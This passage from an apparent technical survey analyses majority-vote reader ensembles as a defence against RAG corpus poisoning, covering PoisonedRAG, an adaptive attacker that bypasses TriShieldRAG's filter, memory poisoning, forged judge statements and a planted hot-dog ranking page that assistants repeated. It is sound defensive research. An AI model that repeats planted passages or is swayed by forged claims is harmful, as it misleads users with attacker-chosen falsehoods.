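| Question set | Ordinary RAG | VOTE-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 38.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8 | 28.6 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 29.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 61.6 |

The only large gain is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where the questions are multi-hop and extra search queries would help even without voting. On the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, the differences are smaller than the sampling error. Going from three copies to seven added 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.1 on TriviaQA.

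The pooling makes an attack easier, because if any one of the queries retrieves a planted passage, every voter reads it. Xie and Sun argue that the majority will probably be right even if noise misleads one or two voters. But with three voters, two are already a majority, and copies of one model reading the same documents are likely to make the same mistake.

None of this counts against using one model throughout a divided-evidence ensemble, where the variety comes from the passages.

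### Mixing model families

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a real but modest benefit from mixing different models, the obvious remedy if copies of one model are too alike. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had, on average, 6.6% less error than teams made up of copies of each. But it did no better than a team of copies of its best member, and none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model overall. Among mixtures of five, the team's error had a correlation of 0.98 with the members' average error, while the correlation between members' errors barely predicted it. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

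There is only weak evidence that mixing model families helps more under attack, though it may, because a passage adjusted to one model's habits may not work on another. Fortuna and Bertalanič had no attacker, and Thornton and Cui and Liu attacked models one at a time, so none of them compared a mixed committee with a single-family committee under manipulation. The black-box passages in PoisonedRAG misled all eight models tested in that study, and Mohanty and colleagues' mixed panel did no better.

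Cui and Liu's figures show how a mixed committee can be worse than one of its members. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 come from three different companies. If their rates in the table above held on a common set of questions, at least two of the three would repeat the poison on at least 87% of the questions, no matter how their errors overlapped. Qwen 2.5 alone did so on 80%. Mixing families is worth trying only among models that already resist poison reasonably well.

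### A selection procedure

The published rates depend too much on the attack, the prompt and the question set for a designer to choose models from them directly, so the designer has to test the candidates on the system's own questions. A few hundred questions with known answers are enough to start. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of just under 3 percentage points.

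The test should match the conditions in which the reader will work. If each reader will get two passages, the candidates should also get two, because a model that resists one planted passage among ten may well repeat its claim when it is one of only two. Each candidate answers every question with clean passages and again with poisoned ones, which should come from more than one kind of attack. The designer records each candidate's accuracy on clean passages, the attack success rate, and how often the candidate abstains in each condition. The designer then removes models that are easily misled or often wrong on clean passages, however different they are from the rest. Fortuna and Bertalanič's result suggests that this step will matter most in choosing the readers.

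Only then is it worth looking at overlap. For each pair of remaining candidates, the designer counts the attacked questions on which both gave the attacker's answer, and for each possible committee of three, the questions on which at least two did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B fail on 40 and 44 of 200 attacked questions and share 20 of those failures. Two candidates are available for the third place:

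| Third reader | Its failures | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with both | At least two of the three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 44 | 30 | 28 | 16 | 46 |
| D | 56 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 34 |

D fails more often than C but makes a better committee member, because it fails on different questions from the other members. The attacker gets a majority on 46 questions when the committee includes C, which is worse than using A alone, and on 34 when D replaces C. The best single model belongs in every such comparison, since a committee that can't beat it adds computation without any benefit.

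When a designer picks the highest-scoring committee from many, that score tends to overstate the committee's performance. Ten candidate models make 120 possible committees of three, and some will score well by luck on any 200 questions. The designer should therefore keep a second set of questions aside and measure the chosen committee again on those.

These overlap counts apply to a shared-evidence ensemble. In a divided-evidence ensemble, each model's behavior on its own group of passages matters more. The model should find the answer in unpoisoned passages and abstain, rather than repeat the false claim, when its passages are poisoned. A single model that does both well can read every group. A second model is worth adding only if it reads unpoisoned passages about as accurately as the first.

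## When the poison fools most of the readers

Counting shared failures on test questions shows how well one committee did, but not why, or whether two more readers would have helped. Basic probability theory answers both questions in simple cases. It also helps in judging TriShieldRAG, Mohanty and colleagues' panel of models from three vendors that all read the same evidence. Its results are harder to interpret than the headline numbers suggest.

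### Independent readers

Suppose n readers answer a question, where n is odd. The poison fools each reader with probability p, and any reader it doesn't fool gives the correct answer. If the readers fail independently, the attacker wins the vote with probability

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Each term is the chance that the poison fools exactly k readers. With three readers and p = 0.3, it fools exactly two with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.189 and all three with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so the vote fails 21.6% of the time.

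The same sum underlies the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out, the theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, act independently, are equally competent, and are right more often than wrong. Under these assumptions, a jury's chance of error falls toward zero as the jury grows. If the voters are wrong more often than right, the chance of error rises toward one instead.

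| Readers | Vote fails, p = 0.3 | Vote fails, p = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 61.1% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 62.9% |
| 15 | 5.0% | 68.2% |

The right-hand column isn't an extreme case, since a single undefended reader gave the attacker's answer 56% of the time in one of the TriShieldRAG tests. In the PoisonedRAG measurements, two planted passages among five were enough to push that rate above one half on all three question sets. A vote among readers fooled this often would do worse than one reader alone, even if they failed independently.

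The theorem assumes two options, which fits question answering poorly because a reader can also abstain. Under plurality voting, the attacker then needs a majority only of the readers that answer. Suppose each of three readers gives the attacker's answer with probability 0.3, abstains with probability 0.3, and is otherwise correct. The attacker wins 29.7% of the time, up from 21.6% without abstentions, and ties with the correct answer another 21.6% of the time.

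### Questions that fool every reader

Poisoning most directly breaks the assumption that readers err independently, because a passage planted in a shared pool reaches every reader and will mislead all of them on some questions.

Keep p at 0.3, but suppose that the poison fools every reader on 20% of the questions. The remaining 10 percentage points must come from the other 80% of questions, so on those the poison fools each reader with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. If the readers are independent there, the vote fails with probability

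$$P_{\text{fail}} = 0.2 + 0.8 \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.125^k\, 0.875^{\,n-k}.$$

This gives a failure rate of 23.4% with three readers, 21.3% with five and 20.5% with seven. Adding more readers never brings it below 20%. Going from one reader to three lowers the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and all further readers together can lower it by at most 3.4 more.

The same reasoning applies when questions vary more gradually. As the ensemble grows, the vote on each question settles on the answer that most such readers would give, so the failure rate approaches the share of questions on which the poison fools more than half of them. Two sets of readers with the same average p can end up with ensemble failure rates anywhere from near zero to well above p, depending on how their individual failures are spread over the questions.

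*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) expresses the limit as a variance. If ρ is the average correlation between two readers' outcomes (here a correlation, not the poison fraction), the share of readers that are right has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With independent readers, the variance of the fraction fooled shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a fixed positive correlation ρ, it levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. By this measure, n correlated readers are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the example where all readers are fooled together on 20% of questions, ρ is 0.58, so five readers are equivalent to 1.5 independent readers, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.7.

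A smoother model gives each question a hidden difficulty that affects all readers, plus some private luck for each reader, both drawn from normal distributions. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves what happens to a vote as the number of readers grows without limit. In the notation used here, the failure rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

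where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is now the correlation between the hidden scores that decide whether each reader fails. For p = 0.3, the limit is 12% when ρ is 0.2, 23% when it is 0.5 and 28% when it is 0.8. Correlation also softens the damage when most readers fail. At p = 0.56, an endless supply of independent readers would fail on every question, but with ρ = 0.5 the failure rate levels off at 58%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calibrated a model of this type on votes from 28 language models across four tasks, and it predicted the committees' losses on items held out from the fitting. So the model is more than a convenient fiction, though poisoning may produce a harsher pattern than the smooth curve.

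In an ordinary classification task, correlated errors removed most of the gain predicted for a majority vote. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three set-ups of one multimodal language model to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The set-ups were wrong on 15.3%, 13.3% and 14.8% of cases. A majority vote would have been wrong on only 5.7% if their errors had been independent, but it was wrong on 12.3%, one percentage point better than the best set-up alone. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's prediction under weak positive correlation, but the vote achieved only about an eighth of the predicted improvement over the best set-up, which is a sign of strong correlation.

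Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. A common proposal for safety-critical systems was to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption behind it with 27 programs that students at two universities had written independently from one specification. They ran each program on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were hard, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones. Kim and colleagues found that language models also share errors, even across companies and without an attacker, and in poisoning an attacker writes the hard input deliberately.

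### A strong reader among weak ones

The jury theorem also assumes that all voters are equally reliable. Suppose instead that the poison fools one reader 10% of the time and two others 50% of the time each, all independently. The attacker wins the vote if both weaker readers are fooled (probability 0.25) or if the strong reader and exactly one weaker reader are fooled (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). The vote therefore fails 30% of the time, which is less often than either weaker reader alone but three times as often as the strong reader alone.

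How good must the two others be to earn their votes? If the poison fools each of them with probability r, the vote fails with probability

$$r^2 + 2r(1-r)\times 0.1,$$

which equals 0.1 at r = 0.25. Two helpers that each fail less than a quarter of the time therefore improve on the strong reader, even though they are up to two and a half times as easy to fool. Above that rate they make the result worse. Positive correlation between the two helpers lowers the limit further, because the attacker usually wins through both of them failing together.

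### The TriShieldRAG panel

Mohanty and colleagues placed their panel within a three-layer defence. An entry filter checks each passage on its own for suspicious wording, and a trust filter then scores the passages that remain. The label on a passage's source counts for 45% of its score, the vocabulary it shares with the other retrieved passages for 35%, and the retriever's relevance score for 20%. The trust filter drops any passage that scores below 0.35.

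In the final layer, a panel of three models, Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), reads the same surviving passages, at most five of them. The system groups matching answers and accepts the largest group's answer if that group has at least 0.66 of the votes, so two models out of three suffice. Otherwise it discards the least trusted third of the passages, retrieves again, and returns the result of a second vote whether or not the models agree. The published algorithm groups answers by matching them to a list of candidate answers, which a system answering ordinary users' questions wouldn't have.

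The researchers reused PoisonedRAG's questions and planted passages. One attacker used the passages as released. The other was adaptive. This attacker knew how the entry filter worked and changed two points of formatting, leaving the false text itself alone. For comparison, a single model, which the paper doesn't name, read the top five passages with no defence. These are the mean attack success rates over four runs on Natural Questions and three on HotpotQA:

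| Question set | Attacker | One reader, no defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Original | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adaptive | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adaptive | 86% | 85% |

The entry filter accounts for almost all of the fall from 79% to 1%. It blocked the planted passages on 99 of the 100 questions, so the panel nearly always voted on clean evidence. The filter's success was fragile, because every released passage scored exactly 0.5, the lowest score that the filter blocks, and all of that score came from one surface feature. Without the feature, the adaptive passages scored between 0.10 and 0.31, and the filter let all 500 through. Removing the feature also weakened the attack. Its success rate on Natural Questions without a defense dropped from 79% to 56%, probably because the altered passages matched the questions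 less closely and the retriever returned fewer of them.

Only the adaptive results test the panel, and there it gave no measurable protection. On Natural Questions, the full defence did about six points worse than a single reader. The runs don't overlap (61% to 63% with the defence, 52% to 58% without), but they repeat the same 100 questions, so their narrow spread is weak evidence of how the two would compare on other questions. In the paper's question-by-question results, the defended system gave the attacker's answer more often than the single reader on more than twenty questions and less often on seven, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap on these questions. On HotpotQA, the one-point difference could easily be noise, and Mohanty and colleagues claim harm only for Natural Questions.

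The basketball question from the earlier example is one of the hundred. The single reader never answered 5,000 in eight runs, four against each attacker. The full defence gave that answer once, in one of its four runs against the adaptive attacker.

### What repeated runs show about shared causes

The same question-by-question results show that an attack's success depends largely on the question. Against the adaptive attacker, the undefended reader answered each Natural Questions item four times, with the usual randomness in its wording. It gave the attacker's answer all four times on 47 questions, sometimes on 14, and never on 39. If every run had carried the same independent 56% risk of failure, all four runs would have failed on about nine or ten questions, and none would have failed on about four.

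The results on HotpotQA were more extreme. Over three runs, the reader gave the attacker's answer every time on 86 questions, never on 13, and once on the remaining question.

Voting over repeated runs of this reader would therefore gain almost nothing. On Natural Questions, the reader gave the attacker's answer in at least three of the four runs on 53 questions, and in two runs on eight more. With many more runs, the vote would probably fail on between 53% and 61% of the questions, about as often as a single run. The worked example's figure of 20% for questions that mislead every reader now looks optimistic for a heavily poisoned pool. These runs come from one model, so they can't show whether the 47 questions would also have misled every member of a mixed panel. But the defended system gave the attacker's answer in all four of its runs on 44 of them, which suggests that mixing vendors rarely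 helped on the questions where one reader consistently failed.

### Results by poison fraction

To find out how much poison the remaining layers could tolerate, Mohanty and colleagues bypassed the retriever and assembled each set of five passages themselves. They ran the adaptive passages through the trust filter and the panel on the 100 Natural Questions items, once at each level:

| Poisoned passages among five | Poison fraction | Attack success rate | Mean agreement | Questions on which the retry discarded an honest passage |
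|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The 2% in the top row comes from the panel's own mistakes, which happened to match the attacker's chosen answer. With one planted passage, the system usually resisted the attack. With two, the attacker won on 42% of questions, even though genuine passages outnumbered planted ones three to two.

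In the PoisonedRAG measurements, one planted passage misled a single PaLM 2 reader on 48% of the same question set. The TriShieldRAG figures are much lower than that at low poisoning fractions and almost the same at high ones. The panel may deserve some credit for the difference at low fractions. But its members are newer than PaLM 2, and Mohanty and colleagues didn't run a single undefended reader on these assembled sets, so a better model reading alone might have achieved the same 13%.

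### How the retry removed honest evidence

The retry is meant to remove poison by discarding the least trusted third of the passages when the models disagree. It discarded honest passages most often when there was no poison at all, on 11 of the 100 questions. The three models had worded the same fact differently, and the system mistook this for disagreement. Mohanty and colleagues blame this for the 2% failure rate without an attack. The retry never ran when all three models repeated the same false answer.

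They also use the retry to explain why the defence did worse than a single reader on Natural Questions. With enough planted passages, which resemble each other, the trust filter begins to favour them over the genuine ones. When the models disagree, the retry discards the least trusted passage, which is now a genuine one. The panel then votes again on evidence with a larger share of false passages.

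This could happen, but the paper's numbers give little support for it as the main cause. The retry discarded an honest passage on only one question when two of the five passages were poisoned, and on none when three or more were. Honest passages also had higher average trust scores on Natural Questions: 0.555 against 0.388 for the poison when one passage was planted, and 0.493 against 0.441 when four were. A planted passage had the highest score on 2% of questions at a poison fraction of 0.6 and on 32% at 0.8, so an honest passage still scored highest on most questions.

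Honest passages kept that lead under unrealistic conditions, because the researchers had labelled every planted passage as poisoned and the trust filter used the label. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a deployment can already identify the attacker's documents, which is the problem the defence is supposed to solve. Even with the labels, the average planted passage scored above 0.35, the filter's cutoff for dropping a passage. An attacker whose documents carried an ordinary source label would do better still.

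Voting alone, without the retry, could explain much of the additional failure. Three independent readers that each fail 56% of the time lose the vote 59% of the time, which is half of the gap between 56% and 62%. The readers were also unequal. On several questions Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the passages contradicted each other, but the two smaller models outvoted it. If the unnamed baseline model was stronger than Mistral Small and Llama 3.2, the defence replaced one good reader with one good reader and two weak ones, much as in the example where the vote failed 30% of the time and the best reader 10%. The researchers tried giving Claude more weight, so that the two smaller models together no longer reached the 0.66 needed for acceptance. Those splits went to the retry instead, and the outcome didn't change.

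No condition in the experiment separates these explanations. Separating them would require testing the three models voting on unfiltered passages, and each model on its own reading the filtered passages. Mohanty and colleagues say they plan to measure each layer's contribution separately in an extended version.

### Agreement as a sign of truth

If the readers on a panel were independent, their agreement would measure confidence without extra computation. At p = 0.3, three such readers would unanimously give the correct answer 34.3% of the time and the attacker's answer 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer would be false only about 7% of the time.

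If the poison fools every reader on 20% of questions and each reader independently on 12.5% of the others, 27% of the unanimous answers from three readers are false. The share rises to 33% with five readers and 65% with fifteen, so past a certain size, a unanimous panel is more likely to be wrong than right. This happens because fifteen readers rarely all get one of the other questions right, but they all fail together whenever the passage fools everybody.

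Mohanty and colleagues go further and describe their panel's agreement as "anti-correlated with correctness", but most of their table doesn't support this. As the number of planted passages rises from none to four, agreement falls from 0.94 to 0.84 while the attack success rate climbs from 2% to 81%. The correlation between the two over those five rows is about −0.96, so less agreement went with more false answers, as one would hope. Agreement rises again, to 0.96, only when all five passages are poisoned. Including that row weakens the correlation to about −0.23, but their description requires a positive one.

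The table does support the conclusion that agreement is a poor warning of an attack. Agreement moved by only a tenth while the attacker went from almost never winning to winning four times in five. Three models can agree fully, split two to one or all differ, so a mean agreement of 0.84 implies that roughly half of the votes were unanimous. With four planted passages, the attacker won on 81 questions out of 100, so many of those unanimous votes must have been for the attacker's answer. The models also agreed more than independent readers would. If three independent readers lost the vote 60% of the time, as the panel did with three planted passages, they would be unanimous only about a quarter of the time.

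All these figures are averages over a hundred questions at a fixed poison fraction. A designer who wants to use agreement as a warning needs to know how often the answer is right when all three models agree, in a realistic mixture of attacked and clean questions. The paper doesn't report that rate, which would depend heavily on the mixture. If nearly all the attacked questions have fully poisoned pools, the system will be most confident on those questions. An attacker who can plant only one or two passages among five will more often leave some disagreement among the models.

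### Different vendors or separate evidence

The adaptive results are good evidence that three vendors' models reading one pool of passages can fail together, and that choosing them for their different training doesn't reliably prevent this. The panel always read the passages together, so the experiment doesn't test Mohanty and colleagues' other conclusion, that isolating the passages is what makes readers independent. In the probability model, dividing the evidence does remove at least the part of the shared cause of failure that comes from the poison.

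But giving each reader separate evidence wouldn't have prevented the worst results in the table. With three or more planted passages among five, assigning one reader to each passage would give the attacker a majority. Only the rows with one or two planted passages could distinguish the two approaches. A fair test would give the same models the same passages, pooled in one condition and divided in the other, and would also run a single model both ways. Comparing those four results would show how much of any gain came from mixing vendors and how much from dividing the passages.

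### Planted pages and public assistants

The closest public equivalent of a mixed panel is a group of commercial assistants that all search the web. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He had made up everything in it, including the championship on which the ranking was based. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Google's Gemini app, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating the claim within a day. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. A vote with one assistant each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have returned the false ranking by two to one.

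A larger test suggests that assistants often avoid a planted page for reasons unrelated to the model's judgment. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes ten invented, harmless topics, each with planted posts on three public websites. The researchers put three questions about each topic to ten AI search services every day for a week and collected 2,100 responses. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the planted posts on the most topics, and DeepSeek cited them on none. The citation counts don't show whether a service found a page and rejected it or never found it. If it never found the page, the difference comes from the search index, and the services resemble a divided-evidence ensemble more than a panel reading one pool.

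False claims seem to succeed less often when many honest pages contradict them. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them, but the AI summaries above search results did less well. No honest pages contradicted the hot dog ranking, because the championship didn't exist and nobody else had written about it. Dividing the evidence would not have helped there either, because only one reader would have received Germain's page. The others would have found nothing on the subject, so his ranking would have won a plurality vote by one to none.

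## Combining the readers' answers

The ten readers of the basketball passages return ten pieces of text, which the system has to combine into one answer. It first extracts the answer from each text and groups answers that have the same meaning. It then decides how to treat readers that found nothing, counts the answers in each group and compares the largest count with a threshold. Depending on the result, it answers, abstains or escalates the question to a stronger model or a person. An attacker who misleads only two of the ten readers can still succeed if the system handles one of these steps badly.

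### Recognising the same answer

Readers usually put their answers in sentences. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) describes a system that compares only the final results of mathematical questions, because two correct solutions share a result but differ in their working. It takes the boxed answer or, if there is none, the last number in the response. For open-ended questions, it compares whole responses. Short factual questions also require comparing only the answers, but taking the last number is an unreliable way to find them. In "4,700 square feet, because the court is 94 by 50", the last number is 50. Prompting each reader to write its answer on a separate line avoids this problem.

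The system then has to reconcile units and rounding. The NBA court is 28.7 by 15.2 metres, according to *A Model-Based Approach to Shot Charts Estimation in Basketball*. A reader that multiplies those figures gets 436.2 square metres, while one that converts 4,700 square feet gets 436.6, and both answers are right. If the system converts everything to square feet and treats numbers within 1% of each other as equal, it groups both answers with 4,700 and keeps out the international court's 4,520 and the attacker's 5,000.

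Names and descriptions are harder, because code can't list every way of wording them. Systems usually compare their meaning with a model built for another purpose, either a sentence encoder, which measures how close two answers' vectors are, or an entailment model. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested both kinds on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. The encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 to a correct answer and the same sentence with the key fact changed. The entailment model made the opposite mistake, giving pairs of correct answers an average of only 0.29 when they differed greatly in length and 0.27 when one was a full sentence and the other just the name or number.

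Both mistakes can help an attacker. An encoder may put "the court covers 4,700 square feet" and "the court covers 5,000 square feet" in the same group. That group wins easily, but the system still has to show the user one answer from it and may pick the false one. An entailment model may split the correct answers into several small groups, while the attacker's answers, which tend to be worded alike, stay together.

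Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer, so that it learns which part of the answer matters. Adding it to existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 tests. Those tests measured how well disagreement between answers predicts an error, so they don't show how much the encoder would improve a vote, and they involved no attacker.

*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) groups identical answers first, then those with similar vectors, and compares only the remaining pairs with an entailment model. That order is risky here because the vector step could merge a true and a false answer before the entailment model compares them. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) avoids this problem by using only multiple-choice and mathematical tasks, where code can check whether two answers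 agree. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a language model the question and all the answers and tells it to ignore hedging, so that "I guess it's Paris" and "Paris" count as one answer. For ten short answers, a sensible combination is to compare numbers and dates with code and everything else with a language model.

### How a consistent minority wins

Suppose the system skips the grouping and counts identical strings. All eight readers with honest passages get the area right, but each writes it differently, for example "4,700 square feet", "4700 sq ft", "about 436 m²" or "forty-seven hundred square feet". The two poisoned readers both copy "5,000 square feet" from their passages. The false answer gets two votes and each version of the true answer gets one, so the attacker wins with a fifth of the readers. Grouping the answers by meaning would give the true answer eight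 votes to two.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calls this the consistent minority effect. The experiment concerned agent memory, where an assistant stores notes from earlier sessions and retrieves them later, but the voting problem is the same. The memory held ten genuine company policies and one planted false one. For each question, the system drew five random samples of five memories and had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer from each sample. It then tallied the five responses twice, first by counting identical strings and then by having a judging model label each response "correct", "malicious" or "neither" and counting the labels. In one run of 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time under the string count and 13.3% under the label count, a difference due entirely to the counting method because both counts used the same responses.

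The size of that difference is less certain, because the percentages represent 14 and 2 scenarios out of 15. When Sharma repeated the test 30 times per scenario, attack success under the label count was 37.8%. Each sample has a 5/11 chance of including the planted memory, so at least three of the five samples should include it 41.5% of the time, which is close to the measured rate. Sharma did not repeat the string count, but by the same calculation, at least two samples, enough for a matching pair of answers, should include the planted memory about 75% of the time. Unless ties went to the attacker, the 93.3% was therefore probably high by chance, and the gap over repeated runs would be closer to 75% against 38%.

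The labels also make the defence look easier to build than it is. To label a response "malicious" or "correct", a judge needs both the malicious answer and the correct one. The test scenarios specified both, but a working system doesn't have them. It would have to group answers by meaning instead, which is subject to the errors that Hoche and colleagues found.

The label count failed when most samples contained poison. With three planted memories among thirteen, about 80% of samples included at least one, and the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time. With one planted memory in a candidate pool of 20, the attack's success rate fell to 8.0%.

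### Missing answers and thresholds

A reader whose passages don't contain the answer should reply "I don't know", but it may guess or answer from memory instead. RA-RAG, the system described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, therefore scores how well the retrieved documents support each response and replaces poorly supported ones with "I don't know". This removes guesses, along with any correct answers from memory, but it doesn't remove false answers drawn from planted passages, because those passages support them.

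RA-RAG treats "I don't know" as an abstention and moves to the next most reliable source until enough sources have answered. In Sharma's system, "neither" is a vote like any other, so three such responses beat two malicious ones. A win for "neither" lowers the attack success rate but gives the user no useful answer. Sharma counted correct answers only on questions without an attack, where the full defence scored 85% and the undefended system 90%.

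For the basketball question, the choice of rule matters only when some readers of honest passages find nothing useful. The table shows the result of applying five rules to the three votes from the earlier example, each of which has two poisoned readers.

| Rule | 8 for 4,700, 2 for 5,000 | 4 for 4,700, 2 for 5,000, 1 for 4,520, 3 don't know | 1 for 4,700, 2 for 5,000, 7 don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
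| Most votes, ignoring "don't know" | 4,700 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Most votes, with "don't know" as a vote | 4,700 | 4,700 | Abstains |
| More than half of readers that answered | 4,700 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| More than half of all readers | 4,700 | Abstains | Abstains |
| Most votes, and at least three | 4,700 | 4,700 | Abstains |

Requiring a majority of only the readers that answered gives no protection in the last column, because two out of three is a majority. The threshold should therefore depend on the total number of readers or on the number of votes the attacker could control. The last row uses the number of votes the attacker could control. If each reader has one passage and the attacker has planted at most two, a false answer can get three votes only if a reader with an unpoisoned passage also gives that answer.

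Requiring at least three votes also makes the system withhold correct answers that only one or two readers found. Most of the Natural Questions items that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked had fewer than three supporting passages among the top five, so this rule would leave many of them unanswered.

Thresholds also give the attacker an easier goal: stopping the system from answering. Suppose six of ten readers would answer 4,700, and the system requires more than half. If a planted passage displaces one of the six useful passages, only five votes remain and the system abstains. Whether that is acceptable depends on the use. For a medical reference service, no answer may be better than a wrong dose, but a shop's help page that often refuses to answer is nearly useless. Escalation avoids some refusals if the next stage gets new evidence or a better reader. It also carries a risk, since the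 three-vendor panel's retry sometimes discarded honest passages.

### Weighted votes

An unweighted vote counts every reader equally, however often each one fails. If readers err independently and choose between two answers, the most accurate vote weights each reader by ln((1 − r)/r), where r is its failure rate. In the earlier example, poison causes one reader to fail 10% of the time and the other two to fail half the time. Their weights are about 2.2, 0 and 0, so the first reader alone determines the answer, and the ensemble fails 10% of the time instead of 30%. The failure rates have to be measured on attacked questions. The weights have no effect in a divided-evidence ensemble where every reader uses the same model, because the readers differ only in their passages.

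RA-RAG weights the sources instead. It estimates their reliability without human fact-checkers by asking every source a set of test questions. At first all sources have equal weight, and the most common answer to each question is treated as correct. The system then calculates how often each source agreed with that answer, counting only the questions the source answered. If that share is w and there are N sources, the source's new weight is Nw − 1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights and recalculates them until they stop changing. With five sources, one that agrees 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, one that agrees 50% of the time gets 1.5, and one that agrees 10% of the time gets −0.5. A 90% source therefore outvotes two 50% sources.

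*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* reports that weighting sources by estimated reliability beat an unweighted vote and the other methods tested when sources differed in reliability. But the estimate starts from an unweighted vote, so a false majority can mislead it too. If three of five sources give the same false answers to the test questions, they always agree with the majority. They get a weight of 4 while the two truthful sources get −1, and later rounds of estimation don't correct these weights.

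An attacker may not need that many sources. In the paper's tests, each simulated source was accurate at a fixed rate, such as 10% or 90%, which is a fair model of a habitually unreliable website. The PoisonedRAG attacker instead plants a few passages about one question. A well-kept encyclopedia with one altered article would keep its high weight, so its false answer would also count heavily. Source weights therefore work better against sources that are often wrong than against a single false article in a reliable source.

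Weighting by a model's own confidence looks riskier still. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), a method for improving reasoning, adds up the model's confidence in each group of answers, so a few high-confidence answers can outweigh a larger number of low-confidence ones. Poison made the small model tested by Ren and colleagues more confident, so confidence weights may favour the attacker. Some defences with provable bounds use a passage's search rank as a weight, or combine keywords or next-word probabilities instead of finished answers.

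### A further model that writes the answer

The system can also give all the readers' answers to another language model, which writes the final answer. This model can recognize that 436 square metres and 4,700 square feet agree, explain why one reader gave the international figure, and merge long answers that can't be put to a vote. But voting limits the attacker's influence, since two false answers out of ten count as exactly two votes. Without that limit, one confident false answer may influence the model more than several hesitant true ones.

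Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, measured how easily false statements attributed to other judges sway a model. Seven models from seven vendors each judged which of two responses to a question about an image was better. Before giving a final verdict, each model saw a statement about the image that supposedly came from another judge. On the larger of two datasets, forged false statements overturned 35.4% of verdicts that had been correct, while genuine mistakes by other judges overturned 23.6%. On the smaller dataset the rates were 33.2% and 12.5%, but the 12.5% comes from only 38 cases. The forgeries were short and confident, so their style may account for much of the difference.

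These judges had access to the image, yet a false statement changed about a third of their correct verdicts. A model given only the readers' answers has nothing to check them against. But it would usually receive several true answers alongside the false ones, whereas Shu's judges received one statement at a time.

The attacker in this study could alter the messages passed between models. An attacker who can only plant documents cannot do that, but a reader misled by a planted passage will pass on the same kind of confidently worded false claim.

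Shu also tested a defence that uses a vote to check what a judge sees. The judges first answered a question about the image independently. The system then discarded any quoted statement that contradicted the majority of the other judges' answers. This blocked 84.9% of the forged false statements but also discarded 4.9% of the genuine correct ones. It reduced the net loss of accuracy from 20.3 percentage points to 0.5. Like a vote, the check works only while most of the independent answers are right.

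For a reader ensemble, the simplest equivalent is to let the vote choose the answer and have the further model only phrase it. That model should receive the short answers and their counts, without the readers' explanations. A CorruptRAG passage is written to discredit the honest evidence, and a reader that repeated its reasoning would pass it on to the final step, undoing the separation of the passages. A committee can also replace the single further model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that attacks, mostly injected instructions, succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven judging models, compared with 73.8% against one weak model.

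### Why no count can rescue a minority

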